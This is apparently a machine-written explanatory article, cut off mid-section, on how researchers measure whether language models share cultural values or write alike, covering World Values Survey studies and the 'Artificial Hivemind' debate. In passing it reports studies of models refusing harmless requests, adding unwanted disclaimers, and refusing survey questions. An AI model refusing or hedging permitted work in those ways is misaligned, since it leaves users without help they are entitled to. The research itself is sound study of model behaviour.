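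These negative correlations can appear even when the models don't hold opposite values, because the models' differences from their average must add up to zero. If one model is above the average, at least one other must be below it. For three models whose deviations from the shared pattern are unrelated and equally large, the expected correlation is −0.5, and for ten models it is about −0.11. Subtracting the average also removes the shared pattern but leaves the noise, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining differences.

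Subtracting the average among people gives a very different result, with the three models correlating at 0.80 to 0.87. The correlations are high because the models differ from people in much the same way, above all by being more accepting of homosexuality and abortion. A researcher could use the same fifteen answers to show that the models share an outlook unlike most people's, as The Economist's headline suggests, or that they differ from one another, as Tunguz found.

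## Do survey answers tell us what a model does elsewhere?

The map studies record which option a model picks on a survey question. Most people use models for other things, such as advice, drafts or decisions, and a model's survey answers matter to them only if the same values appear in those uses. This is a question of validity, or whether an answer reflects what the question's designers meant to measure.

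### What can the items mean for a model?

The petition item is about a person's past and intentions. A language model has never signed a petition, so "have done" is false, and "would never do" may be the most accurate of the three options. On the map, that option counts as a sign of survival values. With the figures from the earlier worked example, choosing it places a model 1.6 units to the left of one that picks "have done". The two models might differ only in whether they answered as a program or as an imagined person.

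Psychologists can compare people's reports of happiness with other evidence, such as what their friends say about them. It is unclear what would count as such evidence for a model, but each step on the happiness item still moves the model 1.0 unit along the self-expression axis. When asked about trust, people can draw on having been helped or cheated by strangers, while a model may be estimating how trustworthy people are from what it has read. In the worked example, the lowest and highest possible scores on the axis are 10.1 units apart. More than half of that range, 5.8 units, comes from these three items, whose meaning is unclear when a model answers them.

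Models sometimes switch between answering as a person and answering as a program. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) asked ten models how important leisure time was in their lives, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", adding in the second case that an AI doesn't need leisure. Averaging the two answers gives the middle of the scale, which represents neither perspective. The paper therefore compared values using only answers to prompts that asked for a human's perspective. This reduces the switching, but the answers may then show what a model predicts a human would say.

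### Could models have learned the answers?

The World Values Survey publishes its questionnaires and each country's results, so both may be in the models' training text, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has memorized Jordan's results could answer as a Jordanian by repeating them. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian, it came within 0.36 units of Jordan. Either memorized results or general knowledge of Jordanian society would produce such a match. Memorizing the same tables would also make several models agree with one another about Jordan.

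The survey's eighth wave could help separate memory from understanding, because many current models finished training before its results were published. But values change slowly, so a model could predict the new results fairly well by repeating the old ones. New questions without published answers would be a better test, though even these may overlap with the training text. *Knowing But Not Doing* acknowledges this problem with its own scenarios, which come from Reddit posts that models may have read.

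### Does an item work the same way in every group?

Researchers can compare scores between groups only if each item works the same way in every group, a condition they call measurement invariance. A simple formula for an answer is

answer = a + b × value + noise

where "value" is how strongly a respondent holds the underlying value, b is how much the answer rises with it, and a is the answer to expect when it is zero. Strong invariance requires a and b to be the same in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also describes a weaker form, in which only b has to be the same.

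Suppose b is the same for people and models, but training makes models rate homosexuality 2 points more justifiable than people with the same general outlook do. This item alone would then put a model 0.4 map units away from a country with an identical outlook. Like the effect of tone, a shift that all models share distorts their distances from countries but not from one another. But if b differs from model to model, the distances between models are wrong too.

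Invariance can fail among people simply because of how a question is translated. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the survey's item on casual sex refers to fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners in the German version, and to sex outside marriage in the Arabic version. An unmarried couple who live together could disapprove of the first and approve of the second.

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested whether the survey's value scales measure the same thing in every country (measurement invariance) and found that they do not outside rich democracies. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls an earlier attempt with Hermann Dülmer in which the items worked so differently across countries that the statistical analysis never reached a solution. If these tests are right, the distance between Sweden and Pakistan on the map is uncertain even before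 an AI model is added.

Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that such tests apply the wrong standard by requiring items to correlate among individuals, and in the same way in every country. They would instead judge a scale by its external linkages, meaning how well its scores relate to important facts outside the questionnaire. Their example is an index of emancipative values, which can lack any coherence among individuals and still have strong linkages in comparisons between countries. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel added that researchers may define a concept by its parts, as medicine defines health. Good eyesight and low blood pressure can both belong in a measure of health even if people who have one are no more likely to have the other.

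Critics doubt both parts of this defense. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) objects that Welzel and his co-authors give too little theoretical reason for treating values as this kind of composite. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* uses simulations and World Values Survey data to argue that the expected linkages can appear even when the scores are biased. Welzel and his co-authors restated their defense in *Against the Mainstream* (2023).

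Even if Welzel and Inglehart are right about countries, their defense doesn't automatically extend to models. It relies on links between national averages and conditions in each country, such as its political institutions, and those links are not evidence about a computer program. By their criterion, a model's self-expression score should predict some difference in behavior between models that score higher and models that score lower.

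The scales also may not divide models along the same lines as they divide people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models in the main scores, so scales with different names may largely measure the same difference. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier studies in which the factors underlying models' answers looked arbitrary and didn't match those found in people.

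### Do self-descriptions predict behavior?

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) looked for a link between models' survey answers and what they do elsewhere, studying styles of behavior rather than cultural values. Human personality scales may fit models badly, so he wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and their answers formed five highly consistent scales. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them.

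The models' self-descriptions barely predicted these ratings. Across models, the average correlation between the two was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low correlation, because it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, it was −0.14, even though the guardedness ratings were the most reliable of the five. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

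If the same held for cultural values, two models could be far apart on the map yet give users much the same help, or share a position yet behave differently. The evidence for this is indirect, because verbosity and caution are not cultural values. With 25 models, the estimate for any single scale is also imprecise.

### Do models choose by the values they report?

*Knowing But Not Doing* comes closer to cultural values. It turned 3,000 Reddit posts from people seeking advice into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that express different values from Schwartz's list of ten basic values. In one post, a mother learns that her ex-husband plans to take their three-year-old to his new partner's house. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and concentrating on the fun the child will have. Ten models answered these questions and a standard questionnaire in which respondents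 rate how much they resemble the people in 40 short descriptions.

The models looked alike on both measures. On the questionnaire, most pairs of models correlated above 0.85, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's average correlation with the others was 0.70. In the scenarios, every pair correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. Correlations between pairs of human participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The paper concludes that the models have a "highly stable and homogenized value structure".

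Much of the contrast with people could come from unequal amounts of data. Each person's profile rests on about 107 scenarios, and most models' profiles rest on 15,000 questions. Suppose two respondents have identical preferences, and the share of their choices that goes to each value has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across the ten values. With 107 answers each, chance would add an error of about 2.9 points to each share, and their profiles would correlate at only about 0.5. With 15,000 answers each, the error would be about 0.24 points and the correlation would be 0.99.

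Averaging the 47 participants removes most of this noise, and the human average also correlates with the models' average at 0.99. The near-perfect agreement between models is therefore not evidence that their outlook differs from people's. It may mostly show which kinds of action make sensible advice. The shares also hide individual decisions, because two models could each choose the benevolent option in a fifth of the questions but do so in different questions. Counting how often two models pick the same action would show whether a user who switched models would get different advice.

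The questionnaire and the scenarios correlate at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation covers ten values, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over the ten models does little to narrow it because they answer almost identically. Some of the mismatch is also expected, since respect for tradition may rarely solve the problems that people post on Reddit, however much a respondent values it. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an even lower median rank correlation of 0.04 between a questionnaire and free-text replies to situations in another benchmark, STONIC.

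The models' choices seem to depend more on the subject than on which model is answering. *Knowing But Not Doing* plotted each model separately for five subject areas, and the points formed two clusters, one for relationships and ethics and the other for careers, money and education.

### The map's own items as scenarios

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* turned the cultural map's ten items into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. It tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on half of them, measuring the probability each model gave to each option. Under direct questions, all three models clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. The dilemmas moved them further in that direction but also separated them more clearly from one another.

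Part of the original clustering came from how the models handled the questions. Llama refused 10% to 30% of them, depending on the prompt, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. Forced choices remove both the refusals and the middle scores, although they can make a weak preference look like a firm one.

To compare the models with countries, the paper converts each probability linearly to the original answer scale. A model that chooses the tolerant option with a probability of 0.7 gets 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3 on the ten-point homosexuality item. But a person who would choose that option in 70% of such dilemmas might not rate homosexuality 7.3. The models' distances from countries depend on this conversion, but comparing the models with each other requires only their probabilities.

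The dilemmas also have to measure what the survey items measure. In the paper's opening example, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. Opposing the change is supposed to indicate religiosity, but a devout member of a minority religion might welcome it. As a check on the scenarios, 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. For six of the ten items, their survey answers significantly predicted their choices on at least one statistical test. For the other four, the sample may have been too small to show a link, or the dilemmas may measure something else.

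### Personal advice and the survey's averages

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) let models answer in their own words. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage without affection or a job abroad that would mean leaving aging parents. For nine countries, he varied the prompt's language and whether the user named the country. For the United States, he used only English prompts that named no country. Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the countries' scores based on the World Values Survey.

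The country scores are doubtful, so the size of that gap is too. Some countries score exactly 1.00 or 5.00. The paper explains these scores as averages at the end of an item's scale, but a national average can reach the end of the scale only if every respondent in the country gives the same extreme answer. The paper also labels item Q45 as the survey's question on divorce, whereas Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, list divorce as Q185.

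These scores affect the paper's most striking exception, Japan, where the models' advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the country's score. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japan. But Japan scores 5.00, the most individualist score possible, on four of the ten dilemmas. If the models' replies to those four averaged 4, that alone would produce a gap of 0.4 points.

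Comparisons between the models avoid this problem because the same country scores are subtracted from every model's ratings and cancel out. Claude and GPT-5.4 were practically identical on this measure, differing by 0.03 points on average, while Gemini's advice was more than 0.4 points less individualist than theirs.

### What does the language of the question change?

*LLMs and Cultural Values* gave ten models 39 World Values Survey items and 24 items from Hofstede's survey in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 replies. Some prompts changed only the language, and others also told the model to answer as, for example, a Turkish person. The table shows how much the average answers varied across the 11 countries, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

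| World Values Survey item | People | Models, local language | Models, local language and nationality | Models, English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality justifiable | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Abortion justifiable | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Suicide justifiable | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Importance of knowing about science | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Average of all 39 items | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

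On average, the models' answers varied almost as much as people's, but on different questions. Language changed the models' answers about science more than their answers about homosexuality, the topic on which countries differ most. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean exaggerates the gap between people and models on homosexuality, because the models' answers were high. If the averages were about 4 for people and 9 for models, the standard deviations would be 2.4 and 0.9 points, which is still a large difference.

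Naming a nationality in the prompt aligned the models' answers with differences between countries better than changing the language did. On Hofstede's individualism dimension, the models' scores correlated with the countries' at 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.78 when the prompt named a nationality in English, and 0.59 when it did both. Whatever the prompt, models from the United States, Europe and China all leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. People in these four countries answer much like one another, so the models' resemblance to all four is better described as one shared lean. The comparison covered only 11 countries, and others might have matched the models better.

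Vicario and colleagues show that the effect of language depends on the subject. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 of the survey's questions about what is justifiable, in the languages each country's people had used to answer. It condemned bribery, tax evasion and similar acts almost equally in every language. On personal matters such as divorce and euthanasia, its answers varied much less than countries' did and stayed close to those typical of WEIRD societies. On political violence, its answers varied more than countries' did.

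Overall, GPT-4o-mini's answers brought WEIRD countries closer to the others and slightly increased the distances within each group. Countries that share a language were an exception, because the method gives Chile and Argentina the same Spanish answers even if their people disagree. The study covers one model, so it can't show whether other models respond to language the same way.

Jeripity Venkata's comparison suggests that survey answers may not tell us what a model does elsewhere. With the user's country stated in both cases, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Both shifts are small, and with three models tested, neither is clear evidence by itself. If they are real, comparing the models only in English would lead us to misjudge how far apart Claude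 and Gemini are for users who write in their local language.

### Which findings survive a change of method?

Of the survey findings, the direction in which models lean carries over best to other settings. Models favor self-expression or individual choice on the map, in the dilemmas built from its items and in personal advice, and the lean persists across languages. However, these methods are not fully independent, because language models wrote the dilemmas and rated the advice. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Having people rate the advice would be a more independent check.

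How much models appear to differ depends on how they are measured. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten large models looked practically identical when tested with scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* also used scenarios but found differences among three small models. The first paper correlates shares calculated over thousands of choices, which hides disagreements over particular cases. The second uses probabilities, which can reveal a difference between two models even when both would choose the same option.

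The order of the models is more stable, at least within one kind of test. Didenko and colleagues had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in each scenario to place them on the map's two axes. Changing the role, subject, language or temperature could shift the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept much the same order. A shift of that size could change which country a model appears to resemble without changing which of two models is more secular. The order can also be stable when the differences are small, since models that choose the secular option 70%, 71% and 72% of the time could keep their order under every condition.

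Models may rank differently on a questionnaire than on another kind of test. Contreras tested 25 models with direct questions and with short scenarios about the same tendencies, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Someone who wants to know which of two models gives more individualist advice should therefore compare their advice rather than their questionnaire answers.

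## Does the same dispute arise when models write freely?

Models' advice, stories and essays are harder to compare than their survey answers, because free text has no built-in scale, such as 1 to 10. Researchers first have to put the texts on a scale, and disagreements about whether models write alike often result from differences in how they do this.

### Turning text into numbers

Most studies use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train these programs to give texts with related meanings similar lists. Each list is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

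similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and one text had the embedding (3, 4) and another (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing 24 by the product of the two lengths gives a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

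The same similarity score can mean different things in different embedding programs. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar different people's answers to the same prompt were. The same answers averaged 0.657 with one program and 0.727 with another. A threshold such as 0.8 is therefore stricter with some programs than with others.

### The Artificial Hivemind

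In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that models write alike. They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and selected 100 for their main tests. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. At each step, it chose only from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability.

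For 79% of combinations of a model and a request, the 50 replies had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Replies to unrelated requests, which Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

They also found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, but both come from Alibaba, so that match is weak evidence that models from rival companies write alike.

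The main example in Jiang and colleagues' paper is a request for a metaphor about time. They used PCA to plot the replies of 25 models in two dimensions and reported "just two primary clusters". Replies in the larger cluster call time a river, and those in the smaller one call it a weaver.

The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2026) introduced the finding by suggesting that ten people asked for such a metaphor might give ten unique responses. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this, since they had people rate the models' replies but didn't collect any written by people.

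### Two clusters or one river?

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test in 2026 with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics. The team also analyzed replies from 43 of the models in the original study, which the original researchers shared.

In the new data, the two plotted dimensions capture only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding program. Capturing 90% takes 60 to 110 dimensions. This rules out two tight clusters, but it isn't evidence of great variety, because sentence embeddings usually spread over many dimensions.

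Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for clusters without first reducing the data to two dimensions. They used three methods, and each found a median of well over two clusters across the 12 topics. In the 2,150 metaphors about time from the original models, one method found 42 clusters, another found 5 and the third found 4. The number of clusters therefore depends heavily on how finely a method divides the replies. A cluster of embeddings also does not necessarily correspond to one idea.

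To count ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read each reply and label what it compares time to. The table gives the share of replies that use each comparison. The shares can add up to more than 100% because some replies use more than one.

| Time is compared to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 of the original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
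| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The two-cluster description is wrong, because the weaver isn't the second most common comparison in either set. The replies are still highly concentrated. Among the 617 newer replies that commit to one metaphor, 85.1% use the river. The effective number of comparisons, calculated with the formula that Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied to rating scales, is 1.86. An even split between two metaphors would give 2, so these replies are slightly more concentrated than that.

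Time is also an unusually favorable example for the hivemind claim. Of the 12 topics, which include love, silence and food, it produced the least variety within each model's replies. When Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the replies from all the models, it produced the third-least variety.

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. When replies remained similar, they called for changes in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure doesn't show that all methods outside training would fail, and they question whether min-p increases variety at all.

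They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The replies spread over more dimensions. Among the replies Claude could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and Claude could not classify about 40% of the replies, up from 20%. Some of the added variety may therefore be in wording more than in ideas.

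### What similarity should we expect anyway?

Two replies to the same request share a subject and usually a language, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be much more similar than unrelated replies even if they express different ideas. Judging convergence therefore requires a null comparison, meaning how similar the replies would be without convergence.

Jiang and colleagues used a weak baseline, the similarity between replies to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced it with the original models' replies and found a median similarity of 0.11. Almost any two writers, human or model, would score higher than that if they were answering the same request and stayed on topic.

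As a stricter null, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used Claude's labels to identify such pairs for 15 requests, and the pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, with 20% above 0.8. For 50 requests, they used clusters of embeddings instead, and the median was 0.72, with 32% above 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore can't show that two replies share an idea.

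Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 with min-p sampling, and their figures with ordinary sampling were at least as high. That rate is 3.1 times the rate for different ideas under Claude's labels and 1.9 times the rate under clustering. The models' replies are therefore more alike than a shared request alone would make them.

But people's replies would probably exceed this null too, because it includes only pairs with different ideas, and people sometimes share an idea. Suppose that 90% of pairs with the same idea score above 0.8, and 20% of pairs with different ideas do. For 61% of the models' pairs to score above 0.8, about 59% must share an idea (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.2 = 0.61). If only 30% of people's pairs shared one, 41% of their pairs would still score above 0.8, twice the null's rate. A rate two or three times the null's therefore doesn't show that models are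 more alike than people.

The null could also be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues built it from models' replies, so any writing style that all models share would raise the null and hide some of the convergence.

The researchers leave open whether the hivemind is real because they have no human replies to the same requests. A group of people might also favor comparing time to a river, a metaphor that goes back at least to Heraclitus. The researchers ran a small pilot with crowdworkers on three requests but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so they didn't report the results.

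Another of the original measurements has the same problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar replies from 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8, which they interpreted as strong convergence. If each model's replies resembled only that model's other replies, the count would be 1. If it made no difference which model wrote a reply, the count would be about 22, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. We don't know what the count would be if 25 people wrote the replies.

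### Comparing models with human writers

Davey and colleagues compared model replies with human ones, although they used different models and requests. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human replies, and they collected 50 more from each of 23 open models.

| Two replies to the same prompt | Average similarity |
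|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

Replies from different models were more alike than replies from different people, by 0.093 on average. This was true in 12 of the 13 languages, but in Basque, people's replies were more alike. The smallest models sometimes produced incoherent text in languages other than English, which made models' replies less similar without adding ideas.

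Most of the similarity between models would exist among people too. If unrelated replies score about 0.11 here, as they did in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, similarity is 0.64 above that level between models and 0.55 above it between people. Answering the same prompt would then account for about 85% of the models' excess similarity, and the remaining 15% would be specific to models.

The gap between one model's repeated replies and different people's replies is larger, at 0.20, but it compares variation within one model with variation between people, as several of the survey studies did. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for a similar mismatch, because that study compared one model's consistency across two runs with the agreement between two people. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that most people hear from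 many other people but consult the same model, so the variety within that model affects what they encounter.

Length could also distort the results. The models' replies averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. When Davey and colleagues cut all replies to 500 characters, one model's repeated replies remained more alike than different people's replies. They found the same with a measure that counts shared four-character strings instead of using embeddings. But they did not repeat either check on replies from different models, so part of the 0.093 gap may reflect length or format. Wenger and Kenett's similar result on creativity tests held after they controlled for response structure.

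### Similar content in different forms

An embedding condenses a text into one list of numbers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 25 metrics covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

They first asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of replies, with three ratings for each pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the ratings of meaning. A method that matches the replies sentence by sentence correlated more strongly, at 0.606. For the ratings of form, the embedding correlation was only 0.140, which wasn't statistically significant. People's ratings of form depended more on features such as whether both replies used lists.

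Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, with at least 30 valid replies from each model to each request. For every metric, they calculated the average distance between replies to the same request from one model (same), between replies to the same request from two models (different), and between pairs drawn at random from all requests and models (random). They combined these in a score:

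N = (random − different) / (random − same)

A score of 1 means replies from different models are no further apart than replies from the same model, and 0 means they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905, the highest of the 25 scores. For the use of headers, N = (0.507 − 0.404) / (0.507 − 0.080) = 0.24.

| Metric | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
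|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Use of a stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The table supports this, but N depends on the random pairs as well as on the models. The embedding distance between different models is 1.7 times the distance within one model, which could be called a large difference. N is still close to 1 because random pairs are mostly about unrelated subjects, so both distances are small compared with the distance between random pairs.

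Davey and colleagues' figures show how much N depends on the reference distance. Their similarities, converted to distances, are 0.143 within a model, 0.250 between models and 0.343 between people. If unrelated replies are 0.89 apart, the formula gives N = 0.86. Replacing 0.89 with the distance between people answering the same prompt lowers N to 0.47, even though the models' replies are the same.

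Low scores can mislead too. If the request had no effect on whether a reply uses a stock opening, random pairs would differ about as often as pairs from different models, because nearly all random pairs come from different models. N would then be close to 0 even if the models differed only slightly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are a poor upper limit for such metrics, and they treat N as a relative ranking. For stock openings, the models do differ greatly in raw distance, with two replies from different models almost five times as far apart as two from the same model.

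### Are models becoming more alike over time?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a creativity test that involves coming up with unusual uses for everyday objects. It grouped the models into nine periods by release date and measured embedding distances between models from different companies within each period.

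On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models did not cause the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The trend was downward every time for both sets of prompts.

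Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distances between models were shrinking, but distances rose on most of their other metrics. They followed five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Distances between outputs from the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 metrics and fell on 17 of those, so a model's own outputs became more alike by those measures. Distances between different models changed significantly on 21 metrics and rose on 14 of them.

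| Metric | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length in characters | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Use of a stock closing | +169.0% |

Both studies find that distances between embeddings shrink, but they disagree about what this means. Patel and colleagues interpret it as a loss of variety that could limit the ideas users encounter. Qiu and colleagues argue that embeddings hide growing differences in specific content and wording. The sentence-matching result is the best evidence for their view, because that metric compares content and agreed better with people's ratings of meaning. More varied stock closings would do little to help someone looking for new ideas.

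Embedding distance can also fall without the models' typical replies getting any closer. The average cosine distance between two models' replies is the average distance within the models plus a part that depends on how far apart their average embeddings are. In Qiu and colleagues' data for 18 models, variation within models accounts for more than half of the total distance (0.101 of 0.176), and differences between the models' averages account for the other 0.075.

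If the distance within models falls from 0.15 to 0.10 while the distance between their averages stays at 0.08, the total distance between models falls from 0.23 to 0.18. Patel and colleagues collected one reply per model and prompt, so they can't separate the two parts. Some of the convergence they found may come from each model's own replies becoming more alike.

Qiu and colleagues' trend has a different weakness, which is that it rests on five models a year. Their significance tests account for the choice of requests but not the choice of models, and an unusual habit in one model family affects four of the ten model pairs in a year. The count of 14 rising metrics also gives a reply's closing phrase the same weight as its wording.

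The researchers directly tested how training changes the distances, which the cultural map studies did not do. They compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after successive stages of training. The embedding distance between the models was 0.252 after they had learned from example replies. It fell to 0.172 after training on preferences between replies, and to 0.164 after training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Over the same stages, however, the models' use of headers and stock phrases diverged further. For this pair at least, later training made the models more alike in content but less alike in form.

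### Which differences matter depends on the task

Every model should give the same answer when a user asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but a model that always responds to a request for a joke with a knock-knock joke is less useful than one that varies its jokes. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight categories and defines what counts as meaningful variety in each. A factual question with a single answer allows none. Responses to a mathematical problem can use different methods but should reach the same result. Creative writing should vary in elements such as plot, genre or setting, and advice should vary in the views it offers.

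Jain and colleagues tested this idea with 22 people, who judged whether 105 pairs of replies were meaningfully different. Half of the judges received a definition of the relevant kind of difference for each task, and half received only a general one. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Judgments by language models that used the task-specific definitions correlated at 0.90 or higher with those of the people who had the general definition. Embedding distance reached about 0.8 and differences in vocabulary about 0.65. Embeddings did worst on factual questions with one answer, where replies can differ in wording without differing in any way that matters. The sample was small, with only 15 pairs per category, and the study looked at variety within models rather than differences between them.

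For the time metaphors, the relevant difference is what each compares time to. Fifty river metaphors would score badly on this measure, however varied their vocabulary. A reply that compares time to a river is meaningfully different from one that compares it to a thief, even if their embeddings have a similarity of 0.8.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, apply a similar principle to climate change. They asked models for promising solutions and sorted the replies into 48 topics. They then measured which topics became more or less common after later training, using each family's base model as the reference. Unlike an average similarity score, this shows which solutions later training makes less common, but it doesn't show whether people would have named those solutions.

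### What carries over to surveys

Survey answers also need a null comparison, because two models' answers can correlate highly just by following judgments that nearly everyone shares. Until we know how highly people's answers correlate with each other, a high correlation between models is as hard to interpret as a similarity of 0.75 between texts.

Relying on single replies causes the same problem in surveys. If newer models answer survey questions more consistently, the average squared difference between single answers from two models will shrink even if their average answers stay equally far apart. Anyone who compares generations of models using one answer from each model could mistake greater consistency for converging values.

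Surveys have an advantage over free text because the ends of their scales have a meaning. Answers of 1 and 10 on abortion are opposites, but essays for and against abortion could have very similar embeddings because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. High similarity between texts is therefore weak evidence of shared values. The World Values Survey also has answers from tens of thousands of people to the same questions, whereas Davey and colleagues had about three human replies per prompt.

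How similarly models write doesn't show how similarly they answer opinion questions, or vice versa. Models that all compare time to a river can still disagree about Taiwan's independence, as DeepSeek and its American rivals did when The Economist asked them. Models that all rate homosexuality 10 could write quite different stories about a gay couple.

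## How could one test whether models are alike?

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are alike, because the study may have collected too few answers to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, warns that researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of no difference. Anyone who wanted to call models homogeneous could exploit this mistake by asking each model only once.

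Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for a negligible effect to reach statistical significance. Two models from rival companies almost certainly differ a little, so a researcher who repeats the questions often enough will find a difference between nearly any two.

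*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without data on the whole population. A study can show that a difference is too small to matter, but only if someone first decides how large a difference would matter.

### Testing for equivalence

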